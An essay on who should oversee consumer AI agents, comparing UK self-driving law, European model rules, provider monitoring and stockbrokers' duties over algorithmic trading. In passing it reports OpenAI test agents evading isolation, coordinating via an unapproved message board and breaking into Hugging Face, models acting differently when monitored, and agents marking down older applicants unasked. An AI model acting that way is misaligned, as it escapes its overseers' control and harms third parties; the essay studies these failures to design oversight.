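Suppose a regulator authorised an agent to screen applicants for household jobs, exchange messages with them and book interviews, but not to make job offers or spend more than £50. These limits would correspond to the roads and weather for which a car is authorised. One company, probably the agent provider, would be responsible for the agent's behaviour within them, even if another company had developed the underlying model. If the parent asked for something outside the limits, the agent would have to refuse. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough, for the same reason that the Commissions would not rely on a driver's manual.

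The parent would still decide what job to offer and what to pay, and have an employer's ordinary duties. The provider would be responsible for how the agent read CVs and ranked applicants. If the parent told the agent to reject anyone over 40, that choice would be the parent's, like choosing a route. If the agent worked out applicants' ages from their graduation dates and marked older people down without being asked, that would be the provider's failure. Many real instructions would fall between these two cases, such as a request for someone "energetic".

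For an AI agent, the equivalent of a transition demand would be a request for a decision. Suppose one former employer praises a job applicant and another says she was often late. The five requirements in section 7(3) of the 2024 Act could apply to the agent's request as follows.

| Requirement for a car | Possible equivalent for the screening agent |
| --- | --- |
| Any lawful user can perceive the demand | The request reaches the parent through a channel they actually check and stands out from routine notifications |
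| The user has enough time to prepare and take control | The parent has a day to answer and can see both references and the agent's reasoning |
| The car drives safely in the meantime | The agent continues with other applicants but does not fill the job |
| The car gives a further alert when the period ends | The agent reminds the parent and explains what it will do next |
| The car deals safely with a failure to respond | The agent keeps the application open, sends no rejection and tells the applicant about the delay |

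This could work better in one respect than it does on the road, because a decision about two references can usually wait until evening, while a driver may have only seconds to take in the situation on a motorway. The provider can also send the parent the information they need with the request, including the original documents as well as the agent's summary.

If missing a deadline automatically made the parent responsible for everything the agent did next, a provider could send many requests and shift responsibility to the parent whenever the parent was too busy to reply. Section 48(2) suggests a fairer rule, under which the parent would be responsible for leaving an applicant waiting but not for a rejection that the agent sent when it should have held the application. A parent in hospital would need further protection. The Commissions recommended a defence in Scots law for users who cannot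 take over because of a sudden medical condition.

The British scheme removes a duty from the user only when a company has taken on responsibility for the system's driving, which may be its most useful feature. The AI Act's personal-use exemption has no such condition. Britain will also restrict how companies market driving systems. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that the restrictions, which take effect on 7 January 2027, appear intended to separate self-driving systems from those that always need a human driver. A similar rule for agents could stop a company from advertising one that "handles everything" while expecting the parent to check each message.

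### Where the comparison breaks down

Stopping a car usually removes most of the danger, though stopping in a motorway lane creates some. But stopping an agent doesn't undo a rejection it has already sent. The agent would therefore have to ask for a decision before taking any action it could not reverse, and leave that action undone if nobody responded. This default works for a rejection or an unusual payment, but less well when delay is harmful, for example if the best applicant needs an answer by Friday or the family's insurance lapses at midnight. No single default would be safe for every task, so a regulator would have to approve several.

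Tasks also have less definite boundaries than roads. A car can often detect that it has left the motorway or that it is raining. An agent told to "sort out childcare" might move from searching for nannies to negotiating a contract and then to setting up payroll, with no obvious point where it left its authorised range. A regulator could define the range by actions instead, such as sending messages or spending money, but Yan's experiment suggests that these categories may be too broad. Regulators can also compare a car with a careful and competent driver, whose behaviour traffic law describes in detail, but there is no equally settled standard for how a careful parent chooses a nanny.

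Nobody issues such authorisations for consumer agents. For recruitment systems, the AI Act generally lets providers assess their own conformity, so it does not require the public check that a car must pass before it is authorised. Agents also change often, and a regulator might never keep up if it had to examine every update. Under the 2024 Act, users keep their legal protection if the government suspends or withdraws an authorisation and they could not reasonably know. A similar rule would help users of agents. For example, a parent could stay protected when using an agent for a task that the provider had removed from the permitted list overnight without telling them.

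A user-in-charge receives demands from one car at a time, but a parent may have several agents, each with many tasks. Suppose the agents make 30 requests a day, each needing five minutes of thought, and the parent has an hour free in the evening. The parent can answer 12, and the other 18 go to the default, which was meant for occasional silence. To keep up, the parent might start approving requests without reading them. The authorisation would need to limit the total number of requests, because allowing enough time for each one separately would not prevent this overload.

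The parent is also often absent, whereas the user-in-charge must be in the vehicle. If the agent works overnight while the parent sleeps, the closer British equivalent is a car with no user-in-charge, for which the Commissions chose a licensed company over the private owner. Following that example, the agent provider or a specialist firm would detect problems and respond to them. Like remote assistants for cars, its staff could deal only with cases the agent escalated, such as a technical fault or a suspicious message, and leave the parent to choose between two good nannies.

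### The European Law Institute's model rules

A different proposal deals directly with software that acts for consumers. On 15 April 2025, the European Law Institute (ELI), an organisation that drafts model laws, adopted non-binding rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, 2025).

The British scheme starts by protecting the user from the consequences of how the car drives. The ELI project instead started by attributing the assistant's actions to the consumer, who would be bound by any contract it made. In return, the assistant's design had to leave the consumer in ultimate control. Slides from a seminar at Reading that predate the final rules, *Algorithmic Contracts ADM Readiness Consumer Law* (2023), list three means of control: setting the assistant's parameters, halting a contract,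 and suspending or disconnecting the assistant.

The adopted rules keep the emphasis on control. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, Article 6 requires the assistant's supplier to provide a confirmation model or an objection model, or to let consumers opt out entirely. Article 22 limits when the assistant's actions count as the consumer's. Other articles cover conflicts of interest and require the supplier to warn users about trading partners that the supplier knows to be problematic. The duty to warn makes sense because a supplier can see complaints from thousands of customers, while a user sees only one transaction.

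Confirmation and objection models differ when the parent does not answer. If the agent wants to buy a £200 background-check package, under a confirmation model it would wait until the parent agreed. Under an objection model, it would presumably go ahead unless the parent stepped in. Confirmation is therefore closer to the British approach, in which silence leads to the safest available outcome. An objection model requires the parent to keep an eye on pending purchases, and the Law Commissions thought people did this sort of passive watching badly. Objection may still be reasonable for small purchases that the parent can easily cancel.

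The British immunity covers criminal offences and penalties, while the ELI's attribution rule covers contracts, so the two can coexist. A parent could be bound to pay for the background check but not be blamed for how the agent used its result. Because the ELI rules cover contracts between consumers and businesses, they would help the parent control the purchase of the check but would not require anyone to review the rejection of an applicant.

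## What model providers and platforms can watch and stop

Under the British driving rules and the ELI's model rules, a company should keep an automated system within limits and give its user a way to control it. Several companies are already involved when a parent uses the agent to look for a nanny. Each can see some of what the agent does and stop some of it, whether or not the law requires it to.

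### What each company can see and stop

Suppose the agent runs on its provider's servers, uses a model from a second company and computing power rented from a third, and reaches the parent through a phone app.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can stop, and how quickly | What it usually lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | The text the agent sends to the model and the model's replies | Single requests or a customer's whole access, within seconds of deciding to | Who the family is, and whether an action succeeded |
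| Agent provider | Every step, the tools used and the parent's settings | One task, one account, one feature or the whole product, usually within seconds | What the parent wants in a nanny, and anything said outside the agent |
| Cloud host | Who rents the computers and how heavily they use them | The agent provider's whole service, within minutes | Which of the provider's many agents is causing trouble |
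| App store | The app itself and complaints about it | New downloads at once, installed copies only sometimes | What the agent does after installation |
| Operating system | Which programs run on the phone and what they may access | The app or its permissions, at once | Work on the provider's servers |

Each time the agent chooses its next step, it sends the model the material it is working on, so an applicant's CV and the draft rejection both pass through the model provider's servers. How long anyone there could look at them depends on the contract. OpenAI's standard policy for developers has been to keep such records for up to 30 days to check for abuse, though by arrangement it keeps none for some business customers. If the agent provider sends every family's requests under one access key, the model provider can't easily tell the families apart, and cutting off the key would stop all of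 their agents.

A provider can stop an agent much faster than it can notice that the agent should be stopped. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its coding agent against about 30 organisations. It believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the hackers. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it banned accounts as it found them but took ten days to map the operation, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Such monitoring looks for activity like hacking, but an agent that marks down job applicants for gaps in their employment would probably not trigger an alarm.

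A cloud host can reduce what the model provider sees. Amazon's Bedrock service runs other companies' models on Amazon's own systems. According to Amazon's documentation, the model providers have no access to customers' prompts, and Amazon does not store them. An agent provider might choose such a service to protect its customers' privacy, and would then be the only company with a full view of the agent's work.

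App stores and operating systems have a lot of control over the software on a device. In 2011 Google withdrew dozens of malicious Android apps and remotely deleted the copies on people's phones. Deleting the parent's app might not stop a hosted agent, though, because the agent could keep writing to applicants from its provider's servers. Operating systems may be able to monitor agents better as agents do more of their work on the device itself. In late 2025 Microsoft began testing a Windows feature that gives agents their own accounts, so that the computer can distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. This would only partly help the childcare agency whose recruiter uses a browser agent, because the applicant database would still record the recruiter's login.

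The services an agent visits can also block it. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, citing The Register, reports that Amazon has blocked shopping agents from its main site, Walmart admits outside agents through its own gateway, and United Airlines has banned transactions by unauthorised AI bots. These companies see only the agent's dealings with them, and they block agents to protect their own business, which may not help the user.

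No company in the table has both the model provider's knowledge of the model and the agent provider's knowledge of the product. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools and settings. Some risks, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data, are still easier to reduce in the model than in each product built on it. The AI Act requires model providers to give agent providers the information they need to comply, but it doesn't require the two to keep sharing what they observe. If the model provider releases an update that makes the agent quicker to reject applicants, it may not see that effect, and the agent provider may see the rejections without knowing the cause.

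### When the model runs at home

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numerical values that determine the model's behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. If the parent runs such a model on a home computer, the developer can't see what the parent does with it or switch it off. The developer can publish a corrected version or change the licence for later releases, but neither changes the copy the parent already has.

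A parent who runs an agent on a home computer can stop it by shutting down the computer, which may be more reliable than pressing a button in an app. But nobody watches the agent while the parent sleeps, and no company will notice if thousands of agents run at home share a fault.

Many home-built agents fall between the two cases, because their software runs at home but calls a hosted model. The model provider can stop such an agent by refusing its requests. But the parent can connect the agent to another model in a few minutes, perhaps an open-weight one, and the agent keeps its passwords, memory and unfinished tasks. The email service may have more lasting power, because it can withdraw the agent's access to the mailbox.

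### The controls in consumer agents

Most consumer agents ask the user to approve serious actions. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it trained the agent to request permission before actions with real consequences, such as purchases, and to refuse some tasks, such as bank transfers. For sensitive tasks, including sending email, the user had to watch the agent work. Anthropic began testing a browser agent the following month. It let users grant or withdraw the agent's access to individual websites and blocked the agent from financial sites.

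A mode that makes the user watch the agent has the weakness that the Law Commissions identified in drivers. The user has nothing to do except wait for a mistake. Some companies have since given more of the checking to software. Google announced in December 2025 that a second model in Chrome would compare each action the agent proposes with the user's goal. That model does not read the web pages, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic's automated reviewer for its coding agent does a similar job. Such a reviewer moves part of the overseer's work from the user to the company, which chooses what the reviewer blocks.

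Spending limits work best when something other than the agent enforces them. In 2025 the payments company Stripe introduced a payment token that is valid for one seller, up to a set amount and for a set time. If the parent authorises £50 for a background check, an agent that misreads its instructions can't spend £500, because the payment will fail. There is no such simple limit for rejections, although a provider could cap how many an agent sends in a day.

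Account suspension and misuse monitoring are mainly meant to protect other people from a user with bad intentions. They are less suited to protecting a well-meaning parent, or the applicants, from an agent that goes wrong. Suspending the account would stop the agent, but it might also lock the parent out of the records needed to find out which applicants had received rejections.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found four that acted autonomously without a documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Twelve of the 30 agents gave users no way to monitor usage, or only told them when they reached a limit. The Index relies largely on public documentation, so a product may have had a stop button that its maker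 had not described, though this would be little help to users who couldn't find it.

Where controls exist, their effect depends on how people use them. In a statement on the UK launch of Meta's personal agent Muse, CMA (2026) urged customers to check their settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards. The CMA and the data protection regulator also advised people to consider starting in the most limited mode and to check whether a permission covers one task or continues indefinitely. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the choice of oversight to users who may never have used an agent before.

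### What OpenAI's agents did in July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating through an unapproved message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack.

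OpenAI provided the model, set up the agents and ran the test, so it did not face the information gaps that arise when different companies fill these roles. It still failed to stop the agents before they reached another company's systems. METR later established how the agents had cooperated, which suggests that much of the evidence existed but nobody acted on it in time.

The comparison with consumer products is limited because OpenAI was deliberately testing how well the agents could attack, while a parent's agent has a much more ordinary job. But a company with millions of customers would have far more activity to watch than OpenAI had in one test, and less reason to suspect any particular agent. The incident is a reason not to assume that a provider is overseeing its agents merely because it has logs and an off switch.

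Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents* that the Information Commission (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent agent testing. An ICO director said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The enquiries were continuing in October, and the ICO had not found any of the companies in breach.

### What EU law asks of these companies

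From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems listed in Annex III to monitor them after sale. Under Article 72, a provider must actively collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, including, where relevant, how it interacts with other AI systems. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system under Article 20. Disabling a hosted agent could stop recruitment for every customer in one evening. Neither article requires the provider to follow an individual family's search.

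Model providers have separate duties, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could cause serious harm across the EU. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether it belongs in this group. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

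The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI spells out these duties in more detail. A provider that signs it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that tests must show what the model can do with tools and over many steps, since testing it on single questions reveals little about an agent. Providers must also draw on independent evaluators, incident reports and user feedback, and must limit or stop a model's release if the risk is unacceptable.

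The Code also gives a provider five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and 15 days for serious harm to people's health or fundamental rights. These deadlines suit a regulator deciding whether to investigate, but they are too slow to help an applicant who has just been rejected, and an unfair hiring decision is unlikely to count as systemic in any case. Testing before release has a further limit, since models in research cited by Gardhouse and colleagues behaved differently when they expected someone to be monitoring them.

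Liability law is another clue to whom legislators expect to keep watch. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The directive removes that defence for some defects within the "manufacturer's control", including those caused by software updates or by the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it makes or consents to changes, or if it is merely able to supply updates.

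An agent provider that can update its agent every day therefore stays responsible for the agent's safety long after the parent signs up. The maker of a defective component, which may include the model provider, can also be liable. The developer of an open-weight model is less able to repair a copy at the parent's home. The directive also does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

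The directive supports the idea that control brings continuing responsibility, but it would do little for the applicant. It provides compensation for death, injury, property damage and loss of private data. Under its recitals, discrimination and pure financial loss are not enough by themselves, so losing the chance of a job would not qualify. Its test of control also depends on whether a company could have supplied an update, while an overseer needs to intervene in a particular task.

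### What UK regulators expect

On 30 October 2026, the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*. The four are the CMA, the ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the communications regulator Ofcom. Their joint statement describes how existing law applies to personal agents. KBY Technologies, citing the magazine CIO, reports that the statement also says an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it".

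On 16 November the same regulators sent ministers a letter that, according to DRCF (2026), sets out their expectations of "firms bringing these products to market". KBY Technologies' summary of the letter, based on two published accounts, says that before launch firms must check whether they need authorisation, assess the risks and put safeguards in place. They must address fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data, and misleading recommendations or decisions. Their agents must leave users in control and must not undermine the resilience of the systems they connect to. Firms must assess later changes to a product against the same requirements. Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent providers keep their own obligations to customers who act through an agent.

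The letter also includes a complaint, quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), that some firms had spoken to the regulators early but others had not done so consistently or openly. Loosemore, a writer on digital government, argues that ministers also need to act, because the government has published no position on agents that use public services on behalf of citizens.

It is unclear whether "organisations that deploy" an agent include a company that offers one to consumers. Under the AI Act, the deployer is usually whoever uses the system under their own authority, which suggests that the parent is the deployer of a general-purpose agent. The CMA's earlier guidance on agents concerned businesses that use agents to deal with their customers. The law firm Cooley (2026) reads it as placing responsibility on the business deploying the agent, not the company that designed the underlying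 model. On that reading, an agent provider might argue that it only supplies a tool.

The regulators' other documents make that argument difficult. The DRCF introduces its letter to ministers as part of its work on the responsible deployment of personal agents, and the letter sets out expectations for the firms that launch them. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to "develop and deploy" agents in financial services. In this usage, a company deploys an agent by offering it to the public. Cooley's distinction protects a company that only makes the model, but not one that also sells the finished agent. The regulators also do not need to rely on the word "deploy", because consumer law already applies to a trader that supplies a digital product.

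The CMA was more specific about Muse. In its statement, it said that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how an agent works, and it holds suppliers responsible for understanding the risks and acting on them. Customers must be able to easily control what the agent accesses and how independently it acts. After discussions with the CMA, Meta changed its UK terms to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA also intends to review how Muse works in practice.

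These expectations still do not require companies to assign a human overseer. A company could explain the risks, provide good settings and repair faults promptly without having anyone available to check a family's agent on a particular night. An earlier CMA policy paper used a shopping and finance agent as an example. According to the law firm Ashurst, the safeguards in that example included accountability for the agent's actions and mandatory confirmation. Under that model, the company is responsible for the agent, but the consumer still gives approval.

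### Whether these companies should be residual overseers

When no deployer has a duty to watch an agent, the agent provider has the best claim to be the residual overseer. It can see the agent's steps, stop the task and repair the product. It can also find faults that no single household could, because it can compare results across households. Suppose 10,000 families each receive ten applications, and two of every ten applicants have a gap in their employment. The agent rejects about half of all applicants, but it rejects those with a gap ten percentage points more often than the rest.

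One family compares two applicants with eight others. The typical difference from chance alone is √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/8)), or about 40 percentage points, so the family could not tell a ten-point difference from chance. The provider compares 20,000 applicants with 80,000, where the same formula gives about 0.4 points, so it could easily detect a ten-point difference. That difference would justify an investigation, though it would not prove that the agent was unfair, since people with gaps may also have less experience. If the agent were at fault, the provider could correct it for every family with one change on its servers.

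To do this calculation, the provider must find out from private correspondence which applicants have gaps. A duty to oversee could therefore become a reason to keep and search families' messages. The provider can limit this by having software count outcomes and delete the details, and by letting staff open a conversation only when the parent asks or an alert is serious. Checking for racial discrimination is harder, because the provider would need data on applicants' ethnicity. The AI Act lets companies process such data, under certain conditions, to detect and correct bias. But Gardhouse and colleagues observe that the rule is based on the assumption that a company will use the data briefly and then delete them, whereas an agent that keeps changing needs repeated checks.

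The provider also has its own financial interests, since it loses money when it stops a popular feature and may earn money when the agent chooses a particular seller. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets* describes the concern that companies will design agents to steer users towards results that benefit the company. If a background-check firm paid the agent provider for referrals, the provider would be a poor judge of whether families needed so many checks. Outside audits and mandatory incident reports would help, and METR's investigation shows how much an independent body can find when it has access. But audits and reports come after the event, so the parent would still need a stop control that the provider could not override or hide.

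Even an honest provider lacks the context to judge many decisions. It can't know that a parent rejected an excellent candidate because the child was frightened of the candidate's dog. It would also raise many false alarms. If agents for a million households each took ten consequential actions a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would flag 10,000 harmless actions daily. Suspending an account each time would be far too disruptive. The provider could instead hold the flagged action and ask the parent, and reserve a full stop for attacks, technical failures and faults that affect many families. This is close to the division of work the Law Commissions proposed for remote operators, and it seems more realistic than having the provider supervise every nanny search.

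Model providers, cloud hosts and app stores have a weaker claim to being the overseer, because their ways of stopping an agent affect too many others. A cloud host that suspended the agent provider to protect one applicant would interrupt the agents of all that provider's customers. These companies are better suited to stepping in when the agent provider can't or won't act. Some of them may face less legal pressure to do so, because *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

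Companies that can restrict other companies' agents can use that power against competitors. Amazon blocks outside AI shopping assistants while selling through its own, and a phone company with its own agent could restrict a rival's in the name of safety. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a summary of a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, distinguishes independent agents from those built into a marketplace or an operating system, because each raises different concerns. Heavy monitoring duties could make matters worse if only the largest companies could afford to comply, or if users switched to agents they run at home, which nobody monitors.

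The EU's Digital Markets Act deals with a similar conflict. It makes the largest operating system companies allow outside apps and app stores, but lets them protect the device's integrity with measures that are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified. A rule on stopping agents could use the same test and require the company to apply it to its own agent too. A small agent provider would still need a quick way to appeal, since it could lose most of its customers if it were wrongly blocked for even a few weeks.

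## Broker duties over customers' trading algorithms as a precedent

Most of the companies involved with a parent's agent can stop it but have no duty to check what it does. Stockbrokers have had such a duty over their customers' automated trading for more than a decade. In the United States, a broker with access to an exchange must check each order before it gets there, whether a person or a program produced it, and the customer can't switch the checks off.

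### Orders that bypassed the broker

Only members can trade directly on a stock exchange, so everyone else trades through a member, usually a broker. The exchange identifies each broker by a code called a market participant identifier. In the 2000s, some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's code, bypassing the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access. It saved fractions of a second, but the broker might learn of an order only after the exchange had filled it.

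The exchange still treated the customer's order as the broker's, and the broker had to pay if the customer could not. An algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each worth $5,000, commits $5 million a second. A broker that took a minute to notice a fault could face $300 million of unwanted trades, and if the broker collapsed, it could bring down other firms.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). According to *Market Access*, a guidance page from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, the rule effectively prohibits naked access, in which customers' orders reach the market without passing through the broker's controls, because brokers must apply those controls before the trade. The rule covers orders from individual customers as well as from hedge funds and banks.

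### What the American rule requires

The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires two groups of controls. The financial controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because the price or size is out of range or the same order keeps arriving. The regulatory controls must block customers from trading securities that are off limits to them, keep unapproved people out of the trading system, and ensure that surveillance staff receive an immediate report of each executed trade.

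All of these checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A customer can add stricter checks but can't replace or loosen the broker's. A broker can use another company's software to run its checks, but according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, examiners ask whether the vendor's tools meet the rule and how the broker keeps control of the thresholds. They also ask about "soft" blocks, which staff can override, and whether temporary increases in a customer's credit limit expire automatically.

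Under the rule's one narrow exception, a broker may hand some of the regulatory controls to a customer by written contract, but only if that customer is itself a registered broker and has better access to the person behind the trades. The first broker always keeps the financial controls and overall responsibility for the regulatory ones. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* reports the SEC staff's view that the exception does not cover a customer trading for its own account.

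The broker must review whether the controls work at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Nobody has to approve individual orders. People set the limits, software enforces them and staff review the results, which is close to the advance limits that Baum and colleagues propose for agents. In their proposal, however, the person responsible for the agent writes the limits, while under the American rule the broker that the orders pass through does.

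### What the European rules add

EU law calls the same arrangement direct electronic access. *Direct Electronic Access (DEA)* explains that the term covers customers who send orders under a broker's trading code, whether or not they use the broker's own systems. Article 17(5) of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II) requires the broker to assess these customers, limit and monitor their trading, and sign a written agreement under which the broker remains responsible under the directive.

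The chapter on *Direct Electronic Access* in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires a broker to look into a customer's ownership, trading strategies, systems and controls before giving it access. If the customer uses another company's trading software, the broker must ensure that the software includes equivalent checks. The broker bases the customer's limits on this vetting and on later reviews, and the limits must be just as strict when orders bypass the broker's own systems.

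The broker's systems must be able to block or cancel orders that breach its limits, stop a customer's order flow and withdraw the customer's access. If a customer passes its access on to others, the broker must be able to tell the streams of orders apart. A model provider often can't make the same distinction when requests from many families arrive under one access key.

The regulation is also more specific about people and timing than the AI Act, which sets no deadline for an overseer to act. It requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the triggering event. For a firm's own algorithms, *General Organisational Requirements* requires that compliance staff can always reach someone with access to the "kill functionality", which cancels outstanding orders, or have direct access themselves.

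Few consumers have direct electronic access in this sense. EU law excludes customers who can't choose the exact fraction of a second at which their order enters the market, such as people using ordinary trading apps. The European rules are therefore mainly a precedent for supervising professional customers, who have their own engineers and compliance staff.

### India's rules for individual investors

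India has extended brokers' duties to cover individuals who trade by algorithm. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), from the country's securities regulator, SEBI, sets out the framework. It applies to orders that reach a broker through an application programming interface (API), which lets software place orders without anyone using the broker's app.

According to Finsec Law Advisors' *SEBI Issues Guidelines on Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, a company that offers algorithms through a broker's API is the broker's agent in the legal sense, so the broker can't treat the company's software as something the customer brought. Brokers must also secure the connection and handle investors' complaints, while the exchanges supervise the trading and approve the companies that supply algorithms (TaxGuru, 2025). Every algorithmic order carries an identifier,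 and an exchange can use a kill switch to stop all orders from one algorithm.

People who write their own algorithms face lighter rules. QuantInsti's *SEBI’s New Framework for Safer Retail Algo Trading* explains that they must register an algorithm through their broker only if it exceeds a set number of orders per second, and may share it only with close family. The exchanges set that threshold at ten. The threshold makes sense for fast trading, but an AI agent that reads the news and places six orders a day would stay far below it even if its judgement were poor.

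SEBI also distinguishes algorithms whose logic the user can see from "black box" ones. A company that supplies a black box must register as a research analyst, and must register the algorithm again if its logic changes. An agent based on a language model would presumably be a black box, and its supplier could find it hard to keep registering it again if the underlying model changed every few weeks.

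SEBI first planned to apply the framework from August 2025, then moved the date to October after brokers and algorithm vendors asked for more time. A circular issued on 30 September, SEBI (2025), extended the timetable again in stages, with 1 April 2026 as the date for all brokers. There is little evidence so far on whether the framework protects investors.

### One customer, four bad orders

Suppose a customer has $5,000 in an account and tells an AI agent to buy $200 of a company's shares. The shares cost $10 each, so the correct order is for 20. The broker rejects any single order above $1,000 and stops accepting identical orders after three in a minute. These figures are invented, because the American rule leaves brokers to choose appropriate limits.

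| What the agent does | What the broker's checks do | What the customer loses control of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders 20,000 shares, worth $200,000 | The credit check rejects the order | Nothing |
| Orders 200 shares, worth $2,000 | The credit check passes it, but the size check rejects it | Nothing |
| Orders 20 shares again and again | The duplicate check rejects the fourth order | $400 more than intended |
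| Orders 20 shares of a different company with a similar name | Every check passes it | The whole $200 |

Without the duplicate check, the third fault would continue for 25 orders until the money ran out. When the check triggers, the broker can hold the account's later orders and ask the customer what is happening. Surveillance staff also receive a report of the fourth purchase, but they have no reason to question it because only the customer knows the intended company.

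The financial checks are meant to protect the broker and the market, so they are good at catching orders that are too large, too frequent or impossible to pay for. They do not assess whether the customer wanted the trade or whether the trade is wise, so an agent could lose the whole $5,000 through a series of small, valid but unwise orders. Other rules cover a broker's advice, but someone who asks an agent to trade may have received none from the broker.

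Simple size limits still matter because agents make errors of scale. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes an AI trading bot that mistakenly sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. A fixed cap on transfers would have stopped that payment regardless of the bot's confidence.

### How Knight Capital failed

Knight Capital was a large American trading firm that filled orders for retail brokers' customers. In the summer of 2012 its technicians installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but missed the eighth, which still held a discontinued program. On 1 August that program began running, and it kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Courthouse News reports that Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

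In about 45 minutes, Knight traded over 397 million shares. It lost more than $460 million and was left with an unwanted net holding of roughly $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. According to Investment Executive, Knight's systems had sent automated emails about the faulty code before the market opened, but the firm did not act on them. Once trading was under way, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly.

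Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight. The firm had a tool that displayed its risk, but Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes that the firm had not linked it to order entry, so orders kept going out after Knight passed its capital limits. A person had to read the screen, understand it and find a way to stop the router.

The SEC found that Knight had reviewed its controls mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, without considering how the router might malfunction. It also found that the firm had reacted too narrowly to earlier incidents. Finance Magnates' *A Costly Error* lists other gaps the SEC found, including poor controls on installing and testing code and too little written guidance for staff on responding to a serious failure. Knight's annual certification for 2012 did not state that its controls complied with the rule. The firm paid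 a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* identifies the case as the SEC's first action under the rule.

The faulty orders were Knight's own. Its customers had placed ordinary orders and their algorithms had not gone wrong, so the case shows that a broker can cause the kind of failure it is supposed to prevent, but not how well brokers catch customers' mistakes. For agents, I think it matters most that Knight's monitor was not linked to its orders. A provider that shows an agent's activity to its staff but relies on them to stop it by hand is much like Knight, and OpenAI's failure to contain its agents in July 2026 suggests that this can happen even to a company with great expertise.

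### AI agents in brokerage accounts

Brokers face the original problem again, with customers' AI agents in place of hedge funds' algorithms. The American online broker Robinhood began letting customers connect outside agents in May 2026. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes how the customer links an agent to a special account through Robinhood's MCP server. In late September, Robinhood offered all of its roughly 29 million customers agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026).

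Robinhood told Roberts that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for the earlier version, and that agents were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on its platform. If those accounts produced all of the activity, each averaged about 200 transactions a day, although the 30 million may include more than completed trades. Customers can require the agent to ask before it trades, but few people would consider 200 requests a day carefully. They can also limit how much the agent trades at a time. The customer controls both settings, whereas Rule 15c3-5 requires limits that the customer cannot change.

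Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* reports that Robinhood classifies connected agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit. On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of Congress wrote to the SEC about such disclaimers (Foster and Sherman, 2026). Their 13 questions included whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, whether the SEC requires limits on funding and order size, and what liability AI developers bear.

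Rule 15c3-5 applies to orders and makes no exception for those that an AI agent produces. A broker may therefore have to check every order an agent sends to an exchange, even if it does not supervise the agent. The duty falls on the broker with access to the exchange, which may be a firm further along the chain, as Knight was, rather than the company whose app the customer uses. The rule does not settle whether anyone must check that the trades suit the customer.

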